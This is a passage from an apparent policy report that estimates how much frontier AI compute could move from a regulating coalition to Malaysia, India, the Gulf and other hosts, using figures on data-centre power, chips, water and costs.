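The largest figure, 117, comes from Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, describes these as data centres that Malaysia has, but Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) makes clear that they are approved projects. Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* reports that the national electricity utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), supplies 36 finished sites, and that 23 more, with contracts for 3.8 GW, are under construction. Even if all 23 were in Johor, at least 2.3 GW of the state's pipeline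 would not have started construction.

The finished sites were using 23% of the power they had reserved, according to the load figure in The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). Some of the gap is normal, because tenants fill a building over several years. Load is catching up quickly, having more than doubled in twelve months.

Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba have all invested in Johor. Operators there include Japan's NTT, China's ZDATA, Singapore's DayOne, and Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital backs. Google plans to spend $15 billion on data centres and cloud operations in Malaysia over two years, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). At $30 billion per gigawatt, the full sum would pay for about 500 MW of AI data centres, but Google won't spend all of it on AI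 sites.

Public figures don't separate data halls fit for frontier training from ordinary cloud space. Much of Johor's capacity serves social media and e-commerce, and many older halls lack the liquid cooling that GB200 cabinets need. If a quarter to a half of the 875 MW were suitable (a guess), Johor could run 110,000 to 220,000 GB200 chips, at most a little under half a frontier campus. These chips would be spread across many buildings with different owners. The average finished Malaysian site has reserved 125 MW and draws about 29 MW. But Johor's sites are close together, so a tenant with several could link them with almost no network delay.

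### Electricity, water and approvals in Malaysia

Malaysia probably has enough power for the next two years and may run short after that. *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* (Zulkifli, 2026) reports that the government's assurance in late November covered only those two years. AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026) reports that no new gas-fired plant will open in 2026 or 2027, and that the economy minister says the country needs nine more gigawatts of gas capacity by 2032. If turbines take four years to arrive, as assumed for the Gulf, the last orders for 2032 must be placed by early 2028.

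The research firm BMI expects Johor's new data centres to need about 30 TWh a year by 2031, an average of 3.4 GW. Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026) reports that this would exceed 90% of the growth in generation BMI expects across the peninsula. BMI considers grid connections an even tighter limit, since major transmission projects take five to ten years. But Tenaga has promised to connect approved data centres within one year, according to The Star's *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid* (2026). Both timelines can be right, because running a cable to a substation with spare capacity takes months, while building a new high-voltage line to a crowded district takes much longer. The promise is therefore most useful to developers who arrive before the substations fill up.

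Some developers plan to bypass the grid. DayOne and Tenaga's generation arm are exploring up to 1.5 GW of on-site power in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur (Xinhua's *Malaysian, Singaporean firms explore 1.5 GW power solution for Selangor data center* (2026)). Another project would build up to 1.3 GW of off-grid power for an AI park in Pahang, on the east coast (The Star's *Citaglobal, TNB Genco team up for TIZA AI data centre park* (2026)). Both projects are covered only by memorandums of understanding, which don't commit anyone to build them.

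DayOne's solar contracts are firmer. DayOne (2026) says it has signed for about 1.5 GW of panels and 2.2 GWh of batteries, under a headline of over 1 GW of renewable energy. Because Malaysia is cloudy, panels there average about 15% of their rated output over a year, so the contracts would support a steady load of only about 0.23 GW. The batteries could supply that load for nearly ten hours, which is reasonable for a medium-sized site.

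Malaysian electricity isn't especially cheap. The national base tariff that took effect in July 2025 averages 45.4 sen per kilowatt-hour, or about 11 US cents, though large users on high-voltage connections pay different rates. At the average tariff, electricity for a one-gigawatt computing site would cost about $1.2 billion a year, assuming another 25% for cooling and losses. Malaysia plans to open a separate wholesale market for large users in 2029 or 2030, which may change prices again (Zulkifli, 2026, *Malaysia bakal rangka pasaran elektrik khas pusat data menjelang 2029*). The market is meant to protect supply for households and factories, so data centres would presumably bear more of the cost of any shortage.

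Every data centre must also pay for its contracted power for its first five years, whether or not it uses that power, according to *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth*, which describes a meeting between the utility's managers and the broker RHB. Power stations last much longer than five years, and Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia's power system* reports concern that short commitments will make the cost of new plants and lines hard to recover.

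Johor has already refused data centre projects because of their water use. In late 2025 the state banned the two most water-intensive categories of data centre, some of which would have needed 50 million litres a day. The central bank estimates that a 50 MW data centre uses as much water as 2,200 households. At that rate, a gigawatt would use as much as 44,000 households. ZDATA uses only treated wastewater and NTT plans a closed cooling circuit, so water need not stop a well-designed campus. However, cooling without evaporation uses more electricity.

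State approval takes more effort than it did a few years ago. New projects in Johor have to show where their electricity will come from, and increasingly that it will be renewable. Selangor wants 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling. Residents of southern Johor protested against a data centre complex in February 2026, the first such protest in the country. A company that leaves a coalition to escape a review could therefore spend months in a Malaysian one, which covers power and water but not training runs.

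Malaysia's own chip rules hardly affect a company moving into the country. Since July 2025, exporters have needed a strategic trade permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of Malaysia or through it. A company does not need this permit to import chips for use in Johor or to rent them to a foreign customer. The requirement could complicate selling the old chips abroad four years later.

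### Space that Chinese customers leave behind

Under the American rule of November 2026, DayOne, NTT and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL need licences for new chips, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon do not. Bridge Data Centres might count as American if Bain Capital is its ultimate parent, so a change of shareholders could determine whether a Malaysian site gets chips.

The rule also puts pressure on anyone who serves Chinese companies. In the most publicised case, Speedmatrix reportedly operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). On 24 November the United States added Speedmatrix and six related firms to its trade blacklist, and Malaysia began telling operators not to host or serve them.

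How much space this will free is uncertain. An anonymous Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". The source said operators had reserved large amounts of power early to lock in the price, and that half of it was meant for Chinese clients. If this one person's estimate held for Malaysia, about 4 GW of Tenaga's 8.3 GW of contracts would lose their expected users, but most of that power has never been drawn. Chinese customers who keep ordinary cloud services, or who use the chips for recommender systems, would also have no reason to leave.

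Losing Chinese customers would make leakage easier for American developers and harder for everyone else. American companies could move their own chips into the vacated data halls. A local operator would still have to pay its power bill, with no sure way to fill the building. Morrison Foerster explains that it would need a licence even to buy servers from a neighbour that was closing down. The operator's best option may be to lease the space to Microsoft or Google.

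A data hall designed for e-commerce servers needs new cooling and power equipment before it can hold GB200s. A developer worried about stolen model weights might also refuse a building that a Chinese company designed or still partly owns.

Lenders have become more careful. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects without a clear way to comply with American rules could struggle to raise money. DayOne doubled its Johor financing to 30 billion ringgit, about $7.3 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*), but that was a month before the rule.

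### Malaysian headroom

Malaysia's binding limit is electricity, so the headroom calculation starts with load on the grid.

Malaysian data centres used an average of 7% of power in 2026, with a record 9.3% in August. Ahmad Tarmizi (2026), in *Lonjakan pusat data dorong pelaburan solar RM93 bilion*, gives their expected use on the peninsula that year as 10,544 GWh, an average of 1.2 GW. If 7% is 1.2 GW, then 9.3% is about 1.6 GW, which the calculation uses as the December load.

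Existing customers have contracts for 8.3 GW. We assume they will eventually use half of it, or 4.15 GW, because the finished sites have so far used less than a quarter. The committed load still to come is then 4.15 − 1.6 = 2.55 GW, minus any that lapses because Chinese customers leave.

The low growth rate of 0.5 GW a year is slightly below the increase in the year to March 2026. The middle rate of 1 GW is close to the energy ministry's forecast, which has data centres using 11% of national demand of 22.5 GW in 2027, or about 2.5 GW. The high rate of 1.5 GW assumes the off-grid plants go ahead.

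| Case | Growth in load (GW a year) | Commitments that lapse | Still committed (GW) | Headroom by end of 2028 (GW) | Headroom by end of 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | None | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1.0 | A quarter | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| High | 1.5 | Half | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.7 |

In the middle case, four years of growth add 4 GW and existing customers take 1.9 GW, which leaves 2.1 GW. Dividing by 1.25 to account for cooling and losses gives about 1.7 GW of computing capacity by 2030. The same calculation gives about 0.1 GW by 2028. The high case gives 1.4 GW by 2028 and 3.8 GW by 2030.

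These figures are generous for 2030. Official forecasts put data-centre electricity use in Peninsular Malaysia at 73,274 GWh in 2035, an average of 8.4 GW. A straight line from 2026 to 2035 gives about 4.4 GW in 2030, compared with 5.6 GW in the middle case and 7.6 GW in the high case. In *Powering the Digital Economy* (2026), the consultancy Aurora Energy Research delayed its high-demand scenario for Malaysia by ten years to make it more realistic.

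However, a hyperscaler does not have to wait for spare capacity. If Google or Microsoft already holds space in Johor for ordinary growth, it can put a displaced training cluster there and serve the cloud customers from somewhere else.

### India's largest AI campuses

The projects announced in India are bigger than those in Malaysia, but much less of the announced capacity exists. India had about 1.5 GW of data centres at the end of 2025, mostly around Mumbai and Chennai, and mostly for banks, telecoms firms and ordinary cloud customers. The table lists the largest AI projects as their developers had described them by February 2026.

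| Site | Developer | Capacity | What was firm | What was only a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh | Google, with Adani and Airtel | 1 GW | State approval, land and named partners | Later expansion |
| Visakhapatnam | Digital Connexion, a joint venture of Reliance, Brookfield and Digital Realty | 1 GW by 2030 | A preliminary agreement with the state | Nearly everything else |
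| Jamnagar, Gujarat | Reliance | Several gigawatts | Construction, with 120 MW due in the second half of 2026 | The remaining gigawatts |
| Location not announced | Tata's HyperVault, for OpenAI | 100 MW | OpenAI as first customer | Growth to 1 GW |

Google announced its Visakhapatnam campus in October 2025 and said it would invest $15 billion over five years. It now plans to spend the same amount in Malaysia over two years, or two and a half times as much per year. Fifteen billion dollars would cover only about half the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus, so either Adani and Airtel are paying for much of the rest, or Google does not expect to fill the site with chips by 2030.

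Reliance, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, has an unusual advantage at Jamnagar. It already owns the land around its oil refinery there and is building enormous solar farms in the neighbouring district of Kutch, so it depends less on other companies for power. Ambani promised about $110 billion over seven years for AI and related infrastructure. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would buy more than 3.5 GW, but a promise is much less firm than equipment orders. Jamnagar also has a security problem because it is about 400 km from Karachi, and India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones and missiles in May 2025.

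OpenAI's agreement with Tata is the clearest link between an Indian site and a frontier developer. It starts at 100 MW, a twentieth of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI presented it mainly as a way to serve Indian users and keep their data in the country, and the agreement does not commit OpenAI to train models there.

### Power, water and tax in India

India's grid can supply a large campus far more easily than Malaysia's can. India's peak demand is about 250 GW, so a one-gigawatt campus that draws 1.25 GW with cooling would add 0.5% to that. The same campus would add 5.6% to Malaysia's forecast demand for 2027.

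The reliability of India's power supply depends on location. The country has enough generation for most hours, and the system is under the most strain on hot evenings after sunset. Transmission is a bigger problem. Solar farms in Rajasthan have had to cut their output because new power lines were late. A data centre beside a strong substation on the national transmission network can expect good service, but one that relies on a local distribution company will need more backup power.

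Round-the-clock clean power has sold for about 5 rupees per kilowatt-hour in recent Indian auctions, or roughly 5.5 US cents. The winning bidders combine solar, wind and storage, and typically commit to meeting 80% to 90% of the buyer's needs. The grid, still mostly coal-fired, supplies the rest. At the auction price, a one-gigawatt campus would pay about $600 million a year for electricity, half what it would pay in Malaysia. Transmission charges and state surcharges narrow the gap, sometimes by a lot, because Indian states charge industry high prices to subsidise farmers and households.

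Both main campuses are on the coast. Jamnagar is in a dry region, but Reliance already desalinates seawater for its refinery and could do the same for cooling. Visakhapatnam gets more rain, but activists there have objected that the data centres will compete with the city for reservoir water.

India makes many of its own transformers, an advantage when American buyers wait years for imported ones. But it imports almost all of its advanced chips, which come through Taiwan, and gets most of its battery cells from China. A trade dispute with China could therefore delay the battery storage needed for round-the-clock solar power.

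India's tax holiday for foreign cloud companies runs until 2047. Sales to Indian customers must go through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as normal. This favours the kind of compute that leaks. A developer that moved a training run from Britain to India to serve customers worldwide would presumably qualify, while a cloud region built for Indian banks would benefit much less. Indian states add their own incentives. A minister in the rival state of Karnataka put Andhra Pradesh's concessions to Google at 220 billion rupees, about $2.5 billion.

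Domestic demand will compete for the computing capacity India builds. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, its largest market after the United States. Reliance's mobile network has given its customers free access to Google's premium Gemini plan. If these users keep using AI once they have to pay, or if Indian companies adopt software agents as quickly as American ones, new campuses could fill up without any displaced projects.

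### Indian headroom compared with Malaysia's

The Indian calculation is cruder because no single utility publishes what it has contracted. Committed projects are Google's 1 GW, Reliance's first 120 MW and OpenAI's 100 MW, which total 1.2 GW. Ordinary domestic growth takes up another 0.4 GW a year, roughly the pace of 2025. Commitments therefore come to 2.0 GW by the end of 2028 and 2.8 GW by the end of 2030.

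The low case for the building rate, 0.5 GW a year, is slightly above that pace, and the middle case is 1 GW a year. The high case of 2 GW a year would bring India close to 10 GW in 2030, near the top of published forecasts. In the middle case, India adds 4 GW by the end of 2030 and has 4 − 2.8 = 1.2 GW to spare.

| Computing capacity (GW) | Malaysia: low, middle, high | India: low, middle, high |
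|---|---|---|
| Headroom by end of 2028 | 0, 0.1, 1.4 | 0, 0, 2.0 |
| Headroom by end of 2030 | 0, 1.7, 3.8 | 0, 1.2, 5.2 |

An American company could start much sooner in Malaysia than in India, because Malaysia has finished buildings with power connections that far exceed their present use. But the usual contrast between a quick, small Malaysia and a slow, vast India is only partly right. In the middle case, neither country can take even a quarter of a gigawatt by the end of 2028. India's size matters only in the high case, which requires it to build about five times as fast as it did in 2025. Malaysia cannot sustain such growth for long, because each new gigawatt is large relative to its grid, whereas adding 5 GW would barely change India's national demand.

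Malaysia would probably prefer to stay outside a coalition and comply with the rules attached to its chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that, the day before the new American restrictions took effect, Johari told operators to follow them. But China is one of Malaysia's largest foreign investors, so formal membership of an American-led group would be awkward. Malaysia would find it easy to accept reporting and customer checks, but much harder to accept a foreign veto over training runs in Johor.

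India has even less reason to join, since it already has licence-free access to chips and is offering a tax break to attract foreign compute. It has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory, but between 2016 and 2018 it joined three export-control groups covering missiles, conventional arms and chemicals, partly because membership helped it obtain technology. This history suggests that it would probably accept light conditions if they secured its chip supply and it had a say in writing them.

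### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

The November rule treats these three countries like Malaysia. Each had less than 1 GW of data centres at the start of 2026.

| Host | Approximate peak demand | Main attraction | Main obstacle | Likely position on a coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 45 GW on Java and Bali | Batam is close to Singapore | Mostly coal power, and separate island grids | Outside |
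| Thailand | 37 GW | Spare generating capacity | Reliance on gas, partly imported | Outside, but open to light conditions |
| Brazil | 105 GW | Plentiful hydro and wind power | Taxes on imported equipment | Might join if it helped write the rules |

Thailand is the most likely to gain if Malaysia becomes more selective. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters in July that interest in larger campuses in the south of the country was already growing. The consultancy Aurora nevertheless assumes slower growth than the official targets in its scenarios for Thailand, because of what it had observed there.

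Brazil has the largest and cleanest grid of the three. It is also closest to American users, with a minimum network round trip of about 62 ms between Virginia and Fortaleza, where many Atlantic cables land. The government introduced tax relief for data-centre equipment in September 2025 through a temporary measure, so investors depended on Congress to keep it in force. Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in 2024, so safety rules would be more familiar to politicians there than in Indonesia or Thailand.

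If each country could build 0.3 GW a year and its existing customers took two-thirds of that, each would have 0.2 GW to spare by the end of 2028 and 0.4 GW by the end of 2030. These rates are guesses, but if they held, the three countries together could host a little more than one frontier campus by 2030, split across two continents.

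## How much frontier compute could move

If the United States belonged to the coalition, strict conditions could move about 5 GW of frontier compute, or 5% of the world total, to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia and India by the end of 2030. If it stayed outside, about 3 GW would leave the coalition, and nine-tenths of that would go to the United States. These are this report's own calculations and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

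The first step finds how much compute would leave if there were room for it elsewhere:

displaced demand = capacity members would otherwise host × share free to move × share for which moving pays

The second step limits each host to the smallest of three amounts: the chips it can obtain beyond existing commitments, its spare power, and the displaced demand that can run at that distance. The estimate assumes that the conditions start on 1 January 2027 and apply only within members' borders, so American operators escape them by moving abroad. If the conditions started a year later, almost no new campuses could have moved by the end of 2028, because even a campus in the UAE takes about 22 months to open.

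### Frontier capacity planned in member countries

The world had roughly 30 GW of AI computing capacity in September 2026. The sites Epoch AI tracks had 13.3 GW, according to a copy of its site data that Globaia published that month, and they cover about 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dividing 13.3 GW by 44% gives 30 GW. This is approximate because the 44% is a share of computing power, not electricity.

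The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The best chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the electricity needed to run each quarter's chips grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). At that rate, 30 GW would become about 110 GW by the end of 2028 and 360 GW by the end of 2030.

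Published forecasts for the end of the decade vary widely. In 2025 Epoch AI considered more than 100 GW plausible by 2030. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) starts from only 2.3 GW "today", which is hard to accept because the two largest American sites alone had that much by late November. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, expects about 370 GW by 2031. It assumes annual growth slows from 2.2 times to 1.25 times, mainly because of limits on the lithography machines that print advanced chips. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also finds that bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

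The estimate assumes 100 GW of capacity at the end of 2028 and 200 GW at the end of 2030, so growth stays close to the trend for two years and then slows. It counts half of this capacity as frontier compute, or 50 GW and 100 GW. The five best-resourced developers used a little less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the industry, so half may be too low by 2030.

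Europe 2031 puts the US share of AI capacity in 2031 at just under 70%, China's at 15%, Europe's at 5% and everyone else's at 11%. It lists almost 24 GW of very large projects in that last group, of which 7.6 GW are in South Korea and Canada. South Korea, Canada, Japan and Australia would all be likely members, so perhaps five of the group's 11 percentage points belong to members. In round numbers, the United States has 70% and the other members, including Europe, have 10%. A coalition with the United States would host 40 GW of frontier compute in 2028 and 80 GW in 2030. Without the United States, the members would host 5 GW in 2028 and 10 GW in 2030.

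### The share free to move

Campuses already under construction will mostly stay where they are. Epoch AI's list includes planned sites only once construction has started, and projects 35.5 GW for December 2028. If the list covers 44% of these sites too, about 80 GW worldwide is already running or being built. That leaves 20% of the capacity planned for 2028 and 60% of the capacity planned for 2030 without a committed site. Companies can still withdraw after construction starts, as OpenAI did from an expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI.

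Some of the uncommitted capacity also has to stay because of data-residency rules, government contracts or users who need fast responses. The estimate treats 80% of uncommitted capacity as free to move if the United States is in the coalition and 60% if it is not. The share is lower without the United States because more of the remaining projects exist to serve local customers.

| | 2028 | 2030 |
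|---|---|---|
| With the United States | 40 × 20% × 80% = 6.4 GW | 80 × 60% × 80% = 38.4 GW |
| Without the United States | 5 × 20% × 60% = 0.6 GW | 10 × 60% × 60% = 3.6 GW |

### The share for which moving pays

In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt site, light conditions cost the company $0.04 billion, medium conditions $2.6 billion and strict conditions $4.8 billion. A project leaves only if the other extra costs of using the best foreign site are lower than the cost of the conditions.

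For the UAE, the extra cost is about $6 billion if the war is short. In that case, an Emirati site would be worth $1.7 billion less than an American one. Companies' current preference for the United States implies at least another $3.5 billion in costs that the Carnegie model leaves out, and security that a careful developer would buy anywhere adds $0.84 billion. If the war is prolonged, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an Emirati site would be worth 7.8% less than an American one, which would raise the total to about $12 billion. Some of these costs probably overlap.

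The extra cost differs between projects, so the estimate assumes it is spread evenly between zero and $12 billion. The share of projects that would leave is the cost of the conditions divided by $12 billion, which gives 0.3% under light conditions, 22% under medium and 40% under strict. Multiplying these shares by the 38.4 GW that is free to move by 2030 gives displaced demand of 0.1, 8.3 and 15.4 GW. The figures for 2028 are 0.02, 1.4 and 2.6 GW.

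### What the five hosts could take

Each entry in the table gives a low, middle and high value, in gigawatts of computing capacity, for a coalition that includes the United States and sets strict conditions.

| Host | Chips | Power | Suited demand (shared by all hosts) | Most the host could take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **End of 2028** | | | | |
| UAE | 0 / 0.8 / 1.2 | 0 / 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.8 / 1.3 / 2.2 | 0 / 0.2 / 1.2 |
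| Saudi Arabia | 0 / 0.3 / 1.15 | 0 / 0.15 / 1.15 | 0.8 / 1.3 / 2.2 | 0 / 0.15 / 1.15 |
| Qatar | 0 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 1.3 / 2.2 | 0 / 0.2 / 0.4 |
| Malaysia | 0 / no limit / no limit | 0 / 0.1 / 1.4 | 0.8 / 1.3 / 2.2 | 0 / 0.1 / 1.4 |
| India | 0 / no limit / no limit | 0 / 0 / 2.0 | 0.8 / 1.3 / 2.2 | 0 / 0 / 2.0 |
| **End of 2030** | | | | |
| UAE | 0 / 2.4 / 3.2 | 0 / 1.2 / 3.2 | 4.6 / 7.7 / 13.1 | 0 / 1.2 / 3.2 |
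| Saudi Arabia | 0 / 0.9 / 2.65 | 0.05 / 0.65 / 2.65 | 4.6 / 7.7 / 13.1 | 0 / 0.65 / 2.65 |
| Qatar | 0 / 0.4 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 1.5 | 4.6 / 7.7 / 13.1 | 0 / 0.4 / 0.8 |
| Malaysia | 0 / no limit / no limit | 0 / 1.7 / 3.8 | 4.6 / 7.7 / 13.1 | 0 / 1.7 / 3.8 |
| India | 0 / no limit / no limit | 0 / 1.2 / 5.2 | 4.6 / 7.7 / 13.1 | 0 / 1.2 / 5.2 |

The low chip entries assume that the US government approves nothing more and withdraws the exemptions it can cancel at short notice. In the middle case, the UAE receives only the 400,000 chips a year meant for American companies, out of a reported 500,000, and Saudi Arabia gets an authorisation as large as Qatar's. "No limit" means that American companies can send as many chips as they can buy. Huawei could raise these limits very little by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps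 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

The power figures are each host's headroom estimates. Qatar had no such estimate, so its entries assume that data centres could take another 3%, 6% or 10% of the country's summer peak by 2028, and twice as much by 2030.

Suited demand is a share of displaced demand. The share is the same for every host because network delay differs little between them. The low case, 30%, covers only inference on released models for which the delay from a distant host is acceptable. The middle case, 50%, is near the top of the range for such inference. The high case, 85%, also includes training and all other work that does not need a fast response.

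In the middle case, the five hosts together could take 0.65 GW by the end of 2028 and 5.15 GW by the end of 2030. The limit is power in every host except Qatar, where it is chips.

### With the United States as a member

The leakage rate also depends on how much capacity members lose. Projects that stay in member countries open three months late under medium conditions and six months late under strict ones, so on any given date some planned capacity is missing. Members would open about 20 GW a year of uncommitted frontier capacity in 2029 and 2030. A three-month delay would leave nearly 5 GW of it unopened at the end of 2030, though companies would finish it soon afterwards.

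| Conditions | Leakage, middle case (GW) | Low to high (GW) | Members' loss (GW) | Leakage rate | Share of world frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **End of 2028** | | | | | |
| Light | 0.01 | 0–0.02 | 0.01 | 100% | under 0.1% |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0–1.2 | 2.5 | 26% | 1.3% |
| Strict | 0.65 | 0–2.2 | 4.3 | 15% | 1.3% |
| **End of 2030** | | | | | |
| Light | 0.06 | 0–0.1 | 0.06 | 100% | under 0.1% |
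| Medium | 4.2 | 0–7.1 | 8.7 | 48% | 4.2% |
| Strict | 5.2 | 0–13.1 | 14.1 | 37% | 5.2% |

Light conditions cause almost no leakage, but they have the highest leakage rate. They don't delay any projects, so the coalition's entire loss comes from the few projects that leave.

Strict conditions have a lower leakage rate than medium ones because the hosts run out of room. By 2030, strict conditions displace almost twice as much demand as medium ones, but leakage is only 1 GW higher. The longer review also doubles the delay for all the demand that stays. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that strict conditions work better, and a government that looked only at the rate would miss that coalition members lose 14 GW under strict conditions, compared with 9 GW under medium ones.

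The estimate also depends on which host countries it includes. Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil might together have another 1.2 GW to spare by 2030, which would raise leakage under strict conditions to about 6.4 GW.

### Without the United States

For a company leaving Britain or Japan, the best alternative would usually be the United States, where it would need no export licence and would not be near a war. The estimate therefore halves the extra cost of moving, to a range of zero to $6 billion. It finds that 43% of the free capacity would leave under medium conditions and 80% under strict conditions.

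If companies choose among non-member countries other than China in proportion to each country's forecast AI capacity, the United States gets 70 of every 76 GW, or about nine-tenths.

| Conditions | Leakage (GW) | To the United States (GW) | To other non-members (GW) | Members' loss (GW) | Leakage rate | Share of world frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **End of 2028** | | | | | | |
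| Light | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 100% | under 0.1% |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 58% | 0.5% |
| Strict | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 65% | 1.0% |
| **End of 2030** | | | | | | |
| Light | 0.02 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 100% | under 0.1% |
| Medium | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 77% | 1.6% |
| Strict | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 82% | 2.9% |

The five named hosts together would gain at most 0.3 GW, about the size of one large building programme in Johor, so their headroom would hardly matter.

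The United States could probably supply the 2.6 GW that the leaving projects would need by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by then, up from 4% to 5% today. The high end of that forecast exceeds the low end by about 40 GW of average demand, fifteen times what the leaving projects would need. An individual project in a crowded area could still wait years for a grid connection.

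The leakage rate is about twice as high without the United States, but the coalition's smaller coverage is the bigger problem. After losses under strict conditions, a coalition without the United States would govern about 6.5 GW of frontier compute in 2030, compared with about 66 GW if the United States were a member.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The starting point is 5.2 GW, the estimate for 2030 under strict conditions with the United States as a member.

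| Assumption | Range tested | Leakage (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts' power headroom | Low case to high case | 0.45 to 7.7 |
| American chip approvals | Low case to high case | 0 to 5.6 |
| World AI capacity in 2030 | 100 GW to 370 GW | 1.3 to 5.2 |
| Average extra cost of a foreign site | $12 billion to $3 billion | 3.8 to 5.2 |
| Displaced demand suited to distance | 30% to 85% | 4.6 to 5.2 |
| Uncommitted capacity free to move | 60% to 90% | 5.2 to 5.2 |

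Spare power affects the leakage estimate most, followed by American chip approvals. Changing the other assumptions can lower the estimate but not raise it, because the five host countries are already full in the middle case. Europe 2031 forecasts 370 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2031. Even if the world reached that level in 2030, the five countries would have no powered buildings for the additional companies that wanted to leave.

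This also limits how much the uncertain cost figures matter. Doubling the average extra cost of a foreign site reduces leakage by only about a quarter, and halving it has no effect. Under medium conditions demand matters more, since there would be only 4.2 GW of suitable projects to fill 5.15 GW of room.

If the United States is not a member, leakage depends more on how many companies want to leave and how much the members had planned to build, because Texas has plenty of room. If moving to the United States cost twice as much as assumed, strict conditions would cause 1.4 GW of leakage instead of 2.9 GW. In Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, Europe reaches 15% of global AI compute by 2031. The members would then host about 20 GW, and if the same shares left, leakage would be 5.8 GW. That is probably too high, because a government that paid for data centres to reduce its dependence on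 other countries would not readily let them move abroad.

### Gulf plans that already have customers

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have announced more than 11 GW of projects, but their combined middle-case headroom in 2030 is 1.85 GW, about a sixth of that. The announced total is a poor estimate of leakage because many of the projects already have owners and customers.

The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is the clearest example. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the site will reach 1,000 MW in the first quarter of 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion, and lists OpenAI as the user. A British project could not count on any of that space. The projection also suggests that the UAE can build slightly faster than in the middle case. Finishing the remaining 800 MW in about fifteen months would mean building 640 MW a year instead of 500, which would raise Emirati headroom in 2028 from 0.2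 to nearly 0.5 GW.

If the estimate counted the other 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus and all of Humain's uncommitted capacity for 2030 as spare, leakage under strict conditions would rise to only 6.6 GW, a little over a quarter more than the middle case. American chip approvals would then limit both the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

Today's spare room may also fill up without any coalition. If half of the 5.2 GW would have gone to other customers anyway, displaced American projects would push those customers out, and the hosts would gain only 2.6 GW because of the conditions. The leakage rate would then be 18% instead of 37%. The middle-case figures are therefore closer to an upper estimate of what the hosts would gain from new construction.

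OpenAI could still weaken the conditions by training in Abu Dhabi and serving its Emirati customers from Texas. The figures above would not include this swap.

### The power one frontier run needs

A few hundred megawatts is less than 1% of a world total of 100 GW, but it could be enough to train a frontier model outside the coalition's conditions. The largest training runs in 2025 used about 100 to 150 MW, according to S&P Global's report on the EPRI and Epoch AI forecast. Epoch AI expects this to grow by 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. One year of growth gives 220 to 435 MW, so 300 MW is a reasonable figure for a frontier run in late 2026.

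At two kilowatts per chip, 300 MW supports 150,000 GB200s. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second. If they ran for 100 days at 40% of that speed, the total would be

150,000 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations

The run would use 13 times the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold often proposed for strict conditions. It would occupy only 0.6% of the world's frontier compute in 2028, so it could take place even if leakage were below 1%.

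In 2028 the hosts would have trouble fitting such a run into their spare capacity. Their combined 0.65 GW is enough for two 300 MW runs, but in the middle case no country has more than 0.2 GW of it. A developer would have to link sites in different countries or take over space that already had a user. By 2030 each of the five hosts would have room for such a run.

By then, however, frontier training runs will probably have grown. The same forecast has the largest runs using 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. All 5.2 GW of leakage in 2030 would barely be enough for one run at the bottom of that range, and it would be spread across the Gulf, Malaysia and India, with no single host having more than 1.7 GW to spare.

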